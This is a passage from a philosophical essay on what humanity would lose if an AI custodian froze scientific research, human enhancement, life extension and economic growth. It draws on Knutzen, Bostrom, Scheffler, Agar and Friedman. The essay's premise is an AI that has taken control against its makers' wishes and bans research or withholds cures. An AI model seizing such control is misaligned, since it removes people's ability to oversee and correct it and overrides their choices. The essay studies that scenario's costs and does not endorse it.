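| Tells people everything and allows research | Yes | Yes, as far as human brains can take it in | Little, since the answers are already available |
| Supplies cures, keeps other answers secret and allows research | Yes | Only as fast as people find it | Yes, though the AI knew first |
| Supplies cures, teaches people and bans research | Yes | Yes, but nobody can check it | No |
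| Bans research and tells people nothing | No | No more than people had at the start | No |

### Is finding things out good in itself?

Perfectionists think it is good for people to develop and use characteristic human abilities, whether or not doing so makes anyone happier. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a version of this view that counts both understanding the world and achieving difficult goals as good. He thinks knowledge that explains many things is more valuable than knowledge of isolated facts. On his account, people stuck forever with an incomplete physics would be missing something important even if none of them minded.

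In *Unfinished Business*, the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen (2023) asks whether scientific discoveries would still matter if scientific progress never made future people any better off. His examples are finding a single theory of all physical forces and learning how common intelligent life is in the universe. He thinks such discoveries obviously would still matter.

Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, would say no. They could add that the test is hard to carry out fairly, because anyone who imagines physicists finding such a theory probably also imagines their delight, and it takes effort to leave that out. An AI might also be able to supply the delight without the theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a walk in the woods on which people feel the excitement Einstein felt at his first glimpse of relativity. A hedonist might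 conclude that a custodian did no harm by closing every physics department if it offered such walks.

The answer to this dispute greatly affects how bad a freeze would be. Knutzen quotes Parfit's contrast between people who, if humanity ended, would regret the lost happiness and people who would regret the lost progress in science, art and justice. Parfit points out that the highest achievements in these areas would come in future generations. Someone who cares most about such achievements could think that a freeze loses nearly everything worth having, even if it keeps everyone as happy as they could be.

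### Would science survive without a ban?

Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* describes a loss that doesn't depend on a ban on human discovery. It discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent "Minds" run the ships and cities, and humans live for about four hundred years in perfect health. Yudkowsky thinks the trouble is that the Minds are there at all, not just that they use people as pawns. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who was powerful enough to defeat the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. If people could have the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds, he asks, wouldn't they prefer it?

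Living without the Minds may not be a real choice. One commenter argued that humans need them for protection from those who would seize power. Yudkowsky objects to having superior beings on the same playing field as humans, where they can do anything that people might have wanted to do for themselves. Their mere existence doesn't bother him, since he thinks the universe probably contains plenty of them already.

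His preferred solution is for people to grow gradually into Minds. A custodian that banned enhancement would rule this out, so humans would be overshadowed for as long as the ban lasted. Tegmark's gatekeeper would also block this path, but it would otherwise interfere very little. People would still have to solve their own problems, and their science might suffer much less than it would under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which has already found the answers.

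In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the same title, explains that Bostrom distinguishes losing paid work, which he thinks a good culture of leisure could replace, from a deeper redundancy in which people have no practical reason even to exercise or study. Research is still allowed in his utopia, but science is either finished or would need something like a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way to continue, so people can only contemplate what others have found.

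Much would still be worth doing. People could enjoy art and conversation, honour a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, or climb Everest instead of taking a helicopter. Hammerton reports that some would find this insufficient, because on one leading theory a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also thinks a world with no further growth need not be monotonous, and compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules. But people in his utopia can redesign their own minds, for instance to appreciate art that no human could follow today. Under a custodian that had frozen human capacities, there would be far less variety.

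Computers have outplayed the world's best chess players for about two decades, and millions of people still play, which is some evidence that people would keep doing things machines do better. But chess players want a good contest, while most physicists want to know the answer. If the answer were available on request, physicists could still agree not to look it up, and physics would become a kind of game. Hurka would still see value in it, since he has argued that good games are valuable because they are difficult, even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. A post on Astral Codex Ten questions whether games would stay interesting. If a computer could calculate from people's genes and training exactly how much each of them could lift, a weightlifting contest would hold few surprises.

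In Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End*, alien Overlords end war and bring about a golden age. They restrict space exploration, as EBSCO's *Childhood's End by Arthur C. Clarke* notes, but the rest of science declines without a ban. There are still plenty of technologists, yet few people do original research, because it seems futile to spend a lifetime looking for secrets that the Overlords probably uncovered long ago. Nobody has given people these answers, so when they stop looking, they lose the knowledge as well as the achievement of finding it. Clarke also blames contentment, because people are too busy enjoying their new freedom to look beyond the present.

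This is a novelist's guess, and chess players have not reacted that way, but it suggests that a custodian could end most research just by letting people know it had the answers. The novel can't show how a permanent freeze would turn out, because the children in it eventually stop being human and merge into a larger being, as the article *Utopian Wasteland* recounts.

### Is it enough that humanity continues?

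The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *The Afterlife* (2012) that much of what people value depends on others living after them. He asks readers to suppose they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Cancer research would then lose most of its point, because a cure may be decades away and nearly all its benefits would go to later generations. Yet researchers today happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see.

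Scheffler finds a purer case in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years but no one has to die early. He finds it plausible that people in that world would sink into apathy, and might even enjoy music and food less. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He admits that this is speculation and that people might react in different ways.

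A frozen humanity would keep most of what Scheffler thinks people need. Parents would have grandchildren, poets would have readers, and religions and nations could last longer than they do now because so little would disturb them. Scheffler holds that valuing something normally involves wanting to preserve it. Knutzen remarks that, as far as this argument goes, "there may as well be indefinite cultural stasis", though people who value progress will want to see it.

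But the cancer researcher is in much the same position as in the asteroid scenario. Her work will never lead to a cure if the custodian forbids it or finished it long ago. Science is also a tradition that many people want to pass on, and a freeze would end it. Scheffler's argument therefore counts against a freeze, but only for people whose projects need new discoveries.

Most humans have never had such projects. Knutzen notes that our ancestors took roughly a million years to get from one style of stone tool to the next. They still had children and, much later, rituals and stories to pass on. People seem to need successors more than progress. However, those ancestors never had progress taken away from them, as the first generations in custody would.

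### Unfinished projects

Knutzen thinks the loss of progress matters in its own right. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped with some of its long-term endeavours unfinished. The goal of science is to understand nature systematically, so people can get closer to completing it. People can keep making art, and that may be very valuable, but art has no such goal, so it doesn't make sense to ask how close they are to completing it.

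Knutzen writes about extinction, but he also imagines that humanity survives and, a million years from now, reaches physical limits that rule out further cultural development. People still have friends, make art and contemplate quantum physics, so their lives may be full of meaning, but humanity as a whole has no further progress ahead of it. A freeze would also end humanity's progress, and it would leave far more undone because it would stop people long before they reached those limits.

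The end of research could be a loss to many more people than the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers, who make up about one person in 900. Knutzen compares science to a relay race, in which every runner on the team wins even though only one crosses the line. Teachers, technicians and taxpayers are part of the team, and so are scientists who died centuries ago. He adds that people can also care about the result without having contributed.

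Suppose the AI custodian completes physics. If it keeps the results to itself, no human ever understands nature, and the project has failed. If it teaches people everything, they gain the understanding that the project was for, though they did not make the final discoveries themselves. Earlier scientists might still deserve some of the credit, because the AI started from what they had discovered. Whether the achievement counts as humanity's depends on whether the AI is part of the human team, which seems doubtful if it took control against its makers' wishes.

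One might doubt that an unfinished project matters if finishing it would make nobody's life better. Knutzen imagines people holding lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, where no one will ever see it. He agrees that this would be pointless, but argues that science is different because it has a valuable goal and participants can understand and care about it. This argument is weaker under AI custody if the AI has already explained everything. The only goal left would be for humans to work out the explanations themselves, and a hedonist will say that this is as pointless as the lights.

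Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, accepts that humanity's projects can give its history meaning but thinks Knutzen counts too few of them. Making art and protecting people's rights also count, and nobody ever finishes them. Even after countries outlaw slavery, people have to keep enforcing the ban. On this view, a frozen humanity that went on making art and protecting rights would keep much of its collective meaning. Masny also argues that it makes no basic difference whether billions of people complete science in fifty years or in five thousand. If that is right, a temporary freeze would do little damage to this meaning, provided people resumed the work afterward.

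The two accounts have different implications for people born long after a permanent freeze began. Knutzen is concerned with projects already under way, and it is doubtful that human science would still be one after ten thousand years without laboratories. The loss might then fall mainly on the generations who saw the work stop. Masny thinks that even a humanity that had never tried to understand the universe would have a reason to start, so on his view each new generation in custody would lose something too.

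## What is lost if humans cannot be enhanced, live far longer or be uploaded?

People in custody could lose their shared projects, and they might also have to keep the bodies and brains they were born with. Enhancement means using technology to raise cognitive abilities, such as memory, or physical ones, such as eyesight, above what healthy people naturally have. Radical life extension means slowing or stopping ageing, so that people stay healthy for centuries.

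A custodian that feared a rival would worry about enhanced engineers, and even more about uploads, which are minds copied from brains onto computers. An upload running a hundred times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in under four days, and it could share the work with copies of itself. Long-lived people would be less dangerous, though someone with 300 years of experience might be better at spotting a weakness. An AI that wanted to save resources would also not want people to stop dying unless they had fewer children.

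### Goods that nobody can yet appreciate

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being posthuman if at least one of its general capacities greatly exceeds what anyone alive could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking and appreciating, and enjoying life and responding well to other people. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. The second claim needs its own defence because a better life might not benefit the person who is changed to live it. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than some Joe Bloggs, but turning Bloggs into Haydn would erase Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs might no longer exist.

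Bostrom's first evidence is what people already want. In one survey, 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or more, but 64 percent said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom suspects that the first question invited people to sound at peace with death, while the second felt more like a real choice. Another study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and about 41 percent would not give up any time. So even frail old people usually want to go on living, though this is weak evidence of how they would feel at 300.

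He makes a similar argument about ability. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. If extra ability is worth having up to the level of the best living musician, it would be odd if it stopped being worth having just above it. He admits that he is relying on anecdotes, and that some people may have become gifted because they were unusually keen.

These arguments make the next small improvement look attractive, but they don't show how good a very different kind of mind would find its life. Bostrom argues that a young child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and that adults may be just as ignorant of feelings no human brain can produce. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests beyond it. Nobody has explored them, but it would be strange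 to assume that everything valuable is in the valley.

He accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, just as the land beyond the ridge probably has deserts. The comparison makes it likely that better lives are possible, but not that people would find them. A free humanity could let a few volunteers try enhancement and learn from the results, whereas people under a custodian that banned it could never find out. If they could have found lives far better than the best human ones, the freeze loses most of what was possible.

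### How many people does ageing kill?

In Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2005), a dragon that stands for ageing demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver them. Scholars explain that nobody can kill the dragon, and an adviser on morality calls the shortness of life a blessing. Engineers eventually discover a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and they take twelve years to build a missile. The missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late. Bostrom thinks people have grown so used to ageing that they no longer see how bad it is, and that finding a cure is urgent.

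In reality, ageing kills about as many people as the dragon eats. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023. United Nations projections reprinted by Statistics Times (2025) give 63 million for 2025. The share due to ageing is harder to establish, because ageing kills through particular diseases. *Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review of an experimental rejuvenation technique, attributes over two-thirds of all deaths to four groups of age-associated disease (cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes). Two-thirds of 60.1 million is about 40 million a year, or 110,000 a day. This is only a rough guide, because those diseases also kill some younger people and the four groups leave out dementia.

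In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the age at which they do most harm. Those whose harm keeps rising with age cause just over two-fifths of the world's disease burden, up from about a quarter in 1990. This share is lower than two-thirds partly because burden measures years of healthy life lost, so a child's death counts for much more than an 85-year-old's. Eliminating the diseases whose harm rises with age would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, raising it to just over 90, while eliminating those that mainly affect infants would add only 3.3 years.

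Even then, people would not live for centuries, because the very old would still die of infections and other causes. Living that long would require stopping ageing itself. If someone's risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly what young adults in the United States face, they could expect to live another thousand years.

The fable makes the case for longer lives look easier than it is. The dragon's victims are as vigorous as the young when the train takes them, whereas most people who die of ageing have already declined. Their deaths also leave room for others. If the number of people alive at once is fixed, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. Even if only total wellbeing matters, longer lives would still be a gain, because people would be ill and bereaved less often and could use what they had learned for longer.

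People in the first generation in custody would lose very little by missing a slow rise in the quality of life, but they would lose a great deal by missing life extension. A 40-year-old who could have lived to 1,000 but dies at 85 loses about 95 percent of their potential remaining years.

In one respect, the fable also fits custody better than it fits the present. Nobody today has a cure for ageing, but a superintelligence might find one quickly. If it withheld the cure, it would resemble a king who had the missile ready and chose not to fire it.

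### Reasons to stay as we are

Nicholas Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that which experiences are valuable depends on one's species, so humans have strong reason to remain human. On this view, the pleasures of posthuman life are not a good reason for humans to become posthuman, because those pleasures would be good for a different kind of being. He also warns that some ways of radically enhancing our minds might kill us, that enhanced people might tyrannise the rest, and that very long lives might lack experiences we now value highly. For example, someone with a thousand years to lose might be too frightened to ski or even drive.

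Bostrom considers the related idea that becoming posthuman would benefit a human no more than becoming a rhododendron would benefit a clover. He replies that a person, unlike a plant, can want to become something else. A woman's need for sleep gives her a reason to sleep, but no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need. He allows that some people might be worse off if they changed, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who wants him to stay human.

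Agar's point about species gives people a reason to refuse enhancement, but it gives a custodian little reason to ban it, because a ban also binds people who have considered his argument and disagree. The danger of tyranny is a better reason for a ban, since one person's enhancement could harm others. However, an AI that can police everyone could presumably stop enhanced people from oppressing others.

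Bernard Williams argued against endless life in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. In Karel Čapek's play of that name, Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir and has been 42 for 300 years. Bored and cold, she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would reach this state. If her character stays the same, everything that could interest someone like her eventually happens. If it changes enough for new things to interest her, it is unclear why she should now look forward to that later person's life. But Williams thought death was an evil for anyone who still has projects that make them want to live, so his argument against living forever is not an argument against living to 200.

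In *What is transhumanism*, Bostrom asks what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive. He suggests that they might have turned into rigid old grumps, or might have kept developing if they had stayed healthy. In a footnote to his posthuman essay, he says that a very long life can avoid becoming static or repetitive only if the mind keeps growing. Some of the value of a long life therefore depends on other kinds of development continuing. If a custodian stopped human ageing but froze knowledge, technology and mental capacities, Williams would be most likely to be right that an endless life becomes tedious.

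The bioethicist Leon Kass objects even to modest extensions of life. He argues that people take their lives seriously because their time is limited, and he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games. The adviser in the fable borrows his phrases, mostly word for word, from critics like Kass. A boy who wants his grandmother back wins the argument against the adviser, but Kass could agree that her death was terrible and still claim that people without a deadline would love and work less wholeheartedly. The evidence for this claim is thin. Global life expectancy has risen by about 24 years since 1950, and people don't seem to have become less serious, but much of that rise came from fewer deaths in childhood.

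G. A. Cohen, a socialist who was conservative about things of value, argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even when we could replace it with something better. Someone who loves a painting may refuse to swap it for a slightly finer one, and people might likewise want to keep the human way of life even if a posthuman one would be better. But Cohen's principle supports life extension at least as strongly, because each death destroys a particular person whom no newborn replaces. It also allows some enhancement. Bostrom thinks people would most clearly remain themselves if they changed gradually and by choice, gained new abilities without losing old ones, and kept their memories and most of their relationships. He compares this to growing up, which changes a child's mind enormously without harming the child. Someone who accepts Cohen's principle could still fear that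 human traditions would disappear if everyone changed.

### Would an upload be anyone?

Suppose a scanner records a person's brain without damaging it, and a computer runs the result. The person gets up and goes home, with no reason to think they are inside the machine. If the scanner had destroyed the brain, everything in the computer would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see how the destruction could turn a copy into the original person. Parfit thought this question matters less than it seems to. In his view, we should care about whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to us, such as memories and intentions, and an upload would have them. Replacing the brain's cells with electronic parts one at a time, over years, might also reassure people who dislike the idea of a sudden copy.

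An upload might not feel anything. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how information is processed, not on what processes it, so they think an accurate upload would have experiences. The philosopher John Searle replied that a computer simulating a brain is no more conscious than a computer simulating a storm is wet. Nobody has a test for consciousness that both sides would accept.

Agar turns Searle's doubt into a wager like Pascal's. If Searle is right, uploading is suicide. If he is wrong, an upload gains fairly little over someone who stayed biological and used the advanced medicine then available. The strength of this argument depends on how long the person would live without uploading. Suppose *q* is the chance that an upload would be conscious and would be you, and only years of life matter. Someone who could live 1,000 years in their body and 10,000 as an upload should upload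 if *q* is above 10 percent. A dying patient with a month left would need a chance of only about 1 in 120,000. A ban on uploading therefore does the most harm if the custodian also bans life extension.

The same ban could also prevent a disaster, because if everyone uploaded and uploads have no experiences, nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Whether the ban sacrifices or protects a great deal therefore depends on whether uploads are conscious, which the people in custody might never discover.

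### The reversal test

The conservative arguments could all be rationalisations of a preference for the familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a poor one. About 60 percent of the first group preferred to keep their reliable service at its current price, and 58 percent of the second preferred to keep their unreliable one. Only about 6 percent of each group chose what the other group had. This is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because one already has it.

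Bostrom and Ord propose a test for the bias, which applies to a custodian's ban as follows:

1. Someone says that it would be worse overall if people could have longer healthy lives or better memories than they do now.
2. Ask whether the opposite change would be better. Suppose the custodian made everyone age faster, so that nobody stayed healthy past 60, or gave everyone a worse memory.
3. Almost everyone would say that this is worse too. They are then committed to thinking that the present level is a peak, with worse results on both sides.
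4. Few of the possible levels are peaks, so it would be a coincidence if we were on one. The person now has to explain why we are. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

The best human lifespan is unlikely to be whatever people happened to have when an AI took over. In 1950, global life expectancy was about 51 years for women and 48 for men. By 2023 it had risen to 76 and 71.5. If an AI had taken over in 1950 and fixed lifespans there, hardly anyone today would think it had picked the right level. The AI might have set the limit to prevent a rival from emerging, but that would not make the limit good for the people living under it.

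*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics with a foreword by Kass, expresses many doubts about longer lives. Bostrom and Ord point out that it also asks whether lives are already too long, and answers that "we would not favor rolling back the average lifespan". It denies that the present average is ideal, but never explains why both shorter and longer lives would be worse.

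Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to explain why the present level might be best, with intelligence as their example:

- *Evolution may already have found the best level.* This is plausible for the size of the heart. But bigger brains once cost our ancestors scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and food and surgery have since made both problems smaller. Evolution also favours having descendants, which is different from living well.
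- *Changing might cost too much.* Schools and laws might need rewriting, but people would pay that cost once and benefit permanently. In a freeze lasting millions of years, the cost of the change would hardly matter.
- *Enhancement could go badly wrong.* It could also go better than anyone expects. An early hominid deciding whether to become as clever as we are could not have foreseen music or medicine.
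- *Enhancement might turn people into someone else.* This has some force for very large changes, though we don't think it bad for children to grow up.

They also have a version that tries to answer all these objections at once. Suppose a chemical in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offer a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Most people would accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the treatment with no chemical in the water, so it is hard to object to their doing so. The same reasoning works for lifespan if pollution makes people age faster and a drug slows ageing to compensate.

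The test does not favour every enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller would mean rebuilding doors and cars for no clear benefit, so a preference for our present height passes. Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test is less decisive about very large changes. It would be a coincidence if the best lifespan were exactly the present one, but much less of a coincidence if it were somewhere between 80 and 1,000 years. We could repeat the test at 90, at 100 and so on, but there might be a good reason to stop at some age, such as evidence that people over 250 get bored.

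Steve Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Jacob Nebel has argued that Cohen's conservatism could make some status quo bias rational. If existing things deserve loyalty because they exist, someone can prefer the human mind as it is without believing that it can't be improved. This defence seems to me too strong for a custodian to use. People in 1950 could have defended their lifespans in the same way, and Cohen's loyalty to existing things would have given them no reason to want their friends to die at the usual age.

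### What conservatives would lose too

Even people who reject posthuman lives would lose a lot if medicine stopped advancing. Kass does not object to curing cancer, and a longer healthy old age within the normal human range would not make anyone posthuman in Agar's sense. Ashwin and colleagues estimate that even without ageing-related diseases, average life expectancy would stay well below the 122 years that Jeanne Calment reached. Healthy life expectancy would rise by 20.4 years, from about 62 today. Freezing medicine at today's level would therefore deprive people of about a quarter of the healthy years they could have had.

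It is harder to say whether people would lose something valuable if they could not live for many centuries. Cohen's principle supports such long lives, Kass opposes them, and Williams's argument counts against them only if people eventually run out of things to live for. The value of greatly enhanced minds depends on whether posthuman goods would be good for us, and the value of uploading also depends on whether an upload would be conscious. If the custodian supplied the cures itself, Kass and Agar would regret little about a ban on radical enhancement, while someone convinced by Bostrom's valley would think people had lost most of the good lives open to them.

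## Does moral progress depend on economic growth?

A custodian AI might freeze technology and economic output but leave people free to argue about right and wrong. Moral progress could still stop, or even reverse, if people become fairer and more tolerant mainly while they are getting richer. The economist Benjamin Friedman defends this link in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. By moral progress he means changes in how a society treats people, such as more tolerance of other races and religions, more social mobility, more generosity to the poor and stronger democracy. He does not mean better theories of ethics, which philosophers might keep improving even as people treated each other worse.

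### Friedman's two comparisons

The mechanism, as Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, sets it out, has five steps:

1. People judge their living standards by comparison. At any one time, the richer people in a country are happier than the poorer ones, but average happiness does not rise as the whole country gets richer.
2. They make two comparisons. They like living better than they or their families used to, and they like living better than the people around them.
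3. Each kind of satisfaction can partly replace the other.
4. So when most people live better than they used to, and expect this to continue, they care less about outdoing their neighbours.
5. Racial discrimination, hostility to immigrants and meanness towards the poor are largely ways of protecting one's own position. They lose their appeal when that position matters less.

Friedman's argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's satisfaction is √(*x* + *y*), where *x* is their gain over their own past and *y* is their lead over their neighbours. If *x* is 0, a lead of one unit raises satisfaction from 0 to 1. If *x* is 9, the same lead raises it only from 3 to about 3.16, so a person whose life has improved has much less to gain from getting ahead of others. But if satisfaction were √*x* + √*y*, the lead would add the same amount whatever the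 value of *x*, and growth would not reduce rivalry. Friedman's argument requires the first formula to describe people better than the second.

Friedman (2005) concludes in *The Moral Case for Growth* that growth matters more than wealth. He says that being rich is "no bar" to a retreat into intolerance once enough citizens feel they are no longer getting ahead. The growth also has to reach most people. Between 1973 and 1993, American income per person rose by 1.7 percent a year, but median family income rose by only 0.3 percent. He blames those two decades for renewed hostility to immigrants and a retreat from affirmative action. In a Carnegie Council talk on the book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he said that people compare their lives with ten or fifteen years ago, or with their parents' lives, rather than with last year.

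A review on the Equitable Growth website compares society, in Friedman's account, to a bicycle that is stable only while it moves. Stagnation is enough to topple it, even without a slump. If this is right, even a comfortable freeze would be dangerous, because after a generation or so nobody would live better than their parents had.

Friedman's history is suggestive, but he doesn't always keep to his own timescale. He says his argument isn't about business cycles, yet he attributes the American immigration quotas of 1921 and 1924 to two downturns just after the First World War. He also concedes exceptions. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s without the strong growth the theory calls for, and China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia had not become democracies. In 2005 he predicted that if China kept growing, it would begin to liberalise politically within his listeners' lifetimes.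 Chinese incomes have more than tripled since then, and in 2018 the government abolished presidential term limits. The prediction could still come true, but so far Chinese politics has moved in the opposite direction.

An audience member at Friedman's talk raised the Indian state of Gujarat, where incomes had grown fast while hatred of Muslims was intense. Friedman replied that nobody thinks economics is the only factor. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with single cases. Wilkinson, in a review also called *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, admired the range of the evidence but complained of "theoretical fragility".

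### Mill's stationary state

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill expected the growth of capital and population to end one day. He called what would follow the stationary state and, unlike most economists of his time, looked forward to it. He disliked a society in which people spend their lives elbowing each other aside. He thought the best condition was one in which no one is poor, no one wants to be richer, and no one fears that other people's ambition will push them back. He hoped to reach it by restraining births and limiting how much anyone could inherit. He thought moral and social progress would then have as much scope as ever, and would be more likely because people would be less absorbed in getting ahead.

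Mill and Friedman agree that rivalry makes people worse. Friedman sees the wish to outdo others as a fixed part of human nature that growth can ease. Mill sees it as a phase of industrial development that people can leave behind once the better minds have educated the rest. Until then, he thinks a struggle for riches is better than letting people "rust and stagnate".

Mill's stationary state is also much milder than a freeze. Inventors keep improving industry, and everyone takes the benefit as shorter hours. If productivity rose by 1 percent a year while output stayed the same, the working week would halve in about 70 years. People could still say that they lived better than their parents, which is all that Friedman's first comparison requires. So Mill does not directly support the idea that moral progress could survive a halt in technology.

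For people in custody, he adds the point about being pushed back. A custodian could guarantee that no one lost anything when a neighbour did well, which would remove one reason for rivalry without any growth.

### Security instead of growth

On a rival account, people become more tolerant when they feel safe. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) that people who grow up taking survival for granted put more weight on freedom and tolerance for the rest of their lives. Values then change as secure generations replace insecure ones. Inglehart's surveys of six Western European countries around 1970 fit this account. Among people over 65, more than ten times as many put order and stable prices first as put free speech and having a say first. Among the youngest adults, the two groups were about equal. But these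 young adults had grown up with both safety and the fastest economic growth Western Europe has ever had, so the surveys fit Friedman's account equally well.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved a moral psychology that adjusts to its surroundings. When people see signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, raids or competition for scarce food, they tend to limit their moral concern to their own group. Where such signs are rare, people can extend their concern to strangers and even to animals. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good. On their account, growth helps because it pays for sewers, food and police, and a society that already had these could do without more growth.

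The accounts make different predictions in only two of four situations.

| Situation | If growth matters | If security matters |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards rise and life is safe | Tolerance grows | Tolerance grows |
| Living standards rise but life is dangerous | Tolerance grows | Tolerance shrinks |
| Living standards stay level and life is safe | Tolerance stalls or shrinks | Tolerance holds or grows |
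| Living standards fall | Tolerance shrinks | Tolerance shrinks |

A comfortable freeze would keep living standards level and life safe. Unfortunately, much of the best evidence is about living standards that fell.

### When people become poorer

In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, the economists Anderson, Johnson and Koyama studied 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Nobody has good figures for medieval incomes, as their VoxEU column explains, so they instead used growing-season temperatures, which researchers estimate from tree rings and similar evidence. When the growing seasons of the previous five years had been colder by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary fluctuation, the chance of a persecution rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points from a baseline of 2 percent, an increase of at least 50 percent.

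Bad weather provides unusually good evidence about causes, because prejudice can't affect it. Its effect on persecution was strongest where the soil was poor and the state was weak, which suggests that hunger made people turn on a minority, particularly where rulers could do little to stop them. But medieval townspeople were losing food they needed, which would not happen to people whom a custodian fed reliably.

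Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke (2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. Right-wing parties that wanted to overthrow the political system did better where the economy had done badly over several years, and growth at the time of the election mattered less. The link was strongest in young democracies, in countries that already had such parties, and above all where governments let the slump drag on. In Germany, the Nazis won under 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues (2021) found that the Nazi vote rose more in districts where spending cuts and tax rises had hurt people most, so withdrawing support from people who depend on it seems to be dangerous in itself.

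Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) covered a longer period, with more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 10 percent to 13. They found nothing similar after ordinary recessions. If incomes can shrink for a year or two without much political damage, it is harder to believe that a lack of growth alone does much.

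### When incomes only stop rising

Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner studied slower growth as well as slumps, using elections in 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. When growth was one percentage point lower, right-wing and nationalist parties won roughly one percentage point more of the vote, while communist parties did not reliably gain. By this estimate, ending growth of 2 percent a year would give right-wing and nationalist parties about two more points. Brückner and Grüner thought extremists were unlikely to win majorities in rich countries unless growth fell drastically.

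Newer work studies zero-sum thinking, the belief that when one person or group gains, others must lose, which may connect slow growth with hostility. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents on how far they agreed with four zero-sum statements, about ethnic groups, non-citizens, international trade and income classes. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

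One test of the effect of growth used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries to place themselves between the claim that people can get rich only at others' expense and the claim that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone. Among 91,029 adults, those whose country had grown faster during their first 20 years tended to be less zero-sum, after allowing for age, year of birth and country. The slope was −0.372 (standard error 0.099), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

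The effect is small, however. One extra percentage point of growth a year throughout childhood and adolescence lowers a person's score by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending growth of 2 percent a year would raise it by about 0.007. By comparison, immigrants to the United States average 0.47 on the American index, and people whose families have lived there for more than three generations average 0.52, though the comparison is rough because the two scales use different questions. A single survey question is also a noisy measure, so the true effect of growth might be several times larger, though still modest. The test doesn't fully separate growth from security either, because children in a shrinking economy probably had less secure childhoods.

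Zero-sum thinking differs from intolerance. Americans who tend to see one group's gain as another's loss want tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect, but they also want more redistribution from rich to poor and more affirmative action for women and Black Americans. This is true even of those who would lose from these policies, such as high earners and men. Friedman thought stagnation made people less generous to the poor. If stagnation has its effect by making people think in zero-sum terms, it might instead make them more willing to share with fellow citizens, but less willing to admit newcomers.

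The survey also found that people whose families had climbed the income ranking were less zero-sum in their thinking, by about 0.022 for each step on a five-step scale, while people whose families had fallen were not clearly more zero-sum. If that asymmetry is real, a society without growth could still become less zero-sum by letting families change places in the ranking, because those who rose would become less zero-sum and those who fell would not become more so. Chinoy and colleagues cannot yet explain the asymmetry, so it is not safe to rely on.

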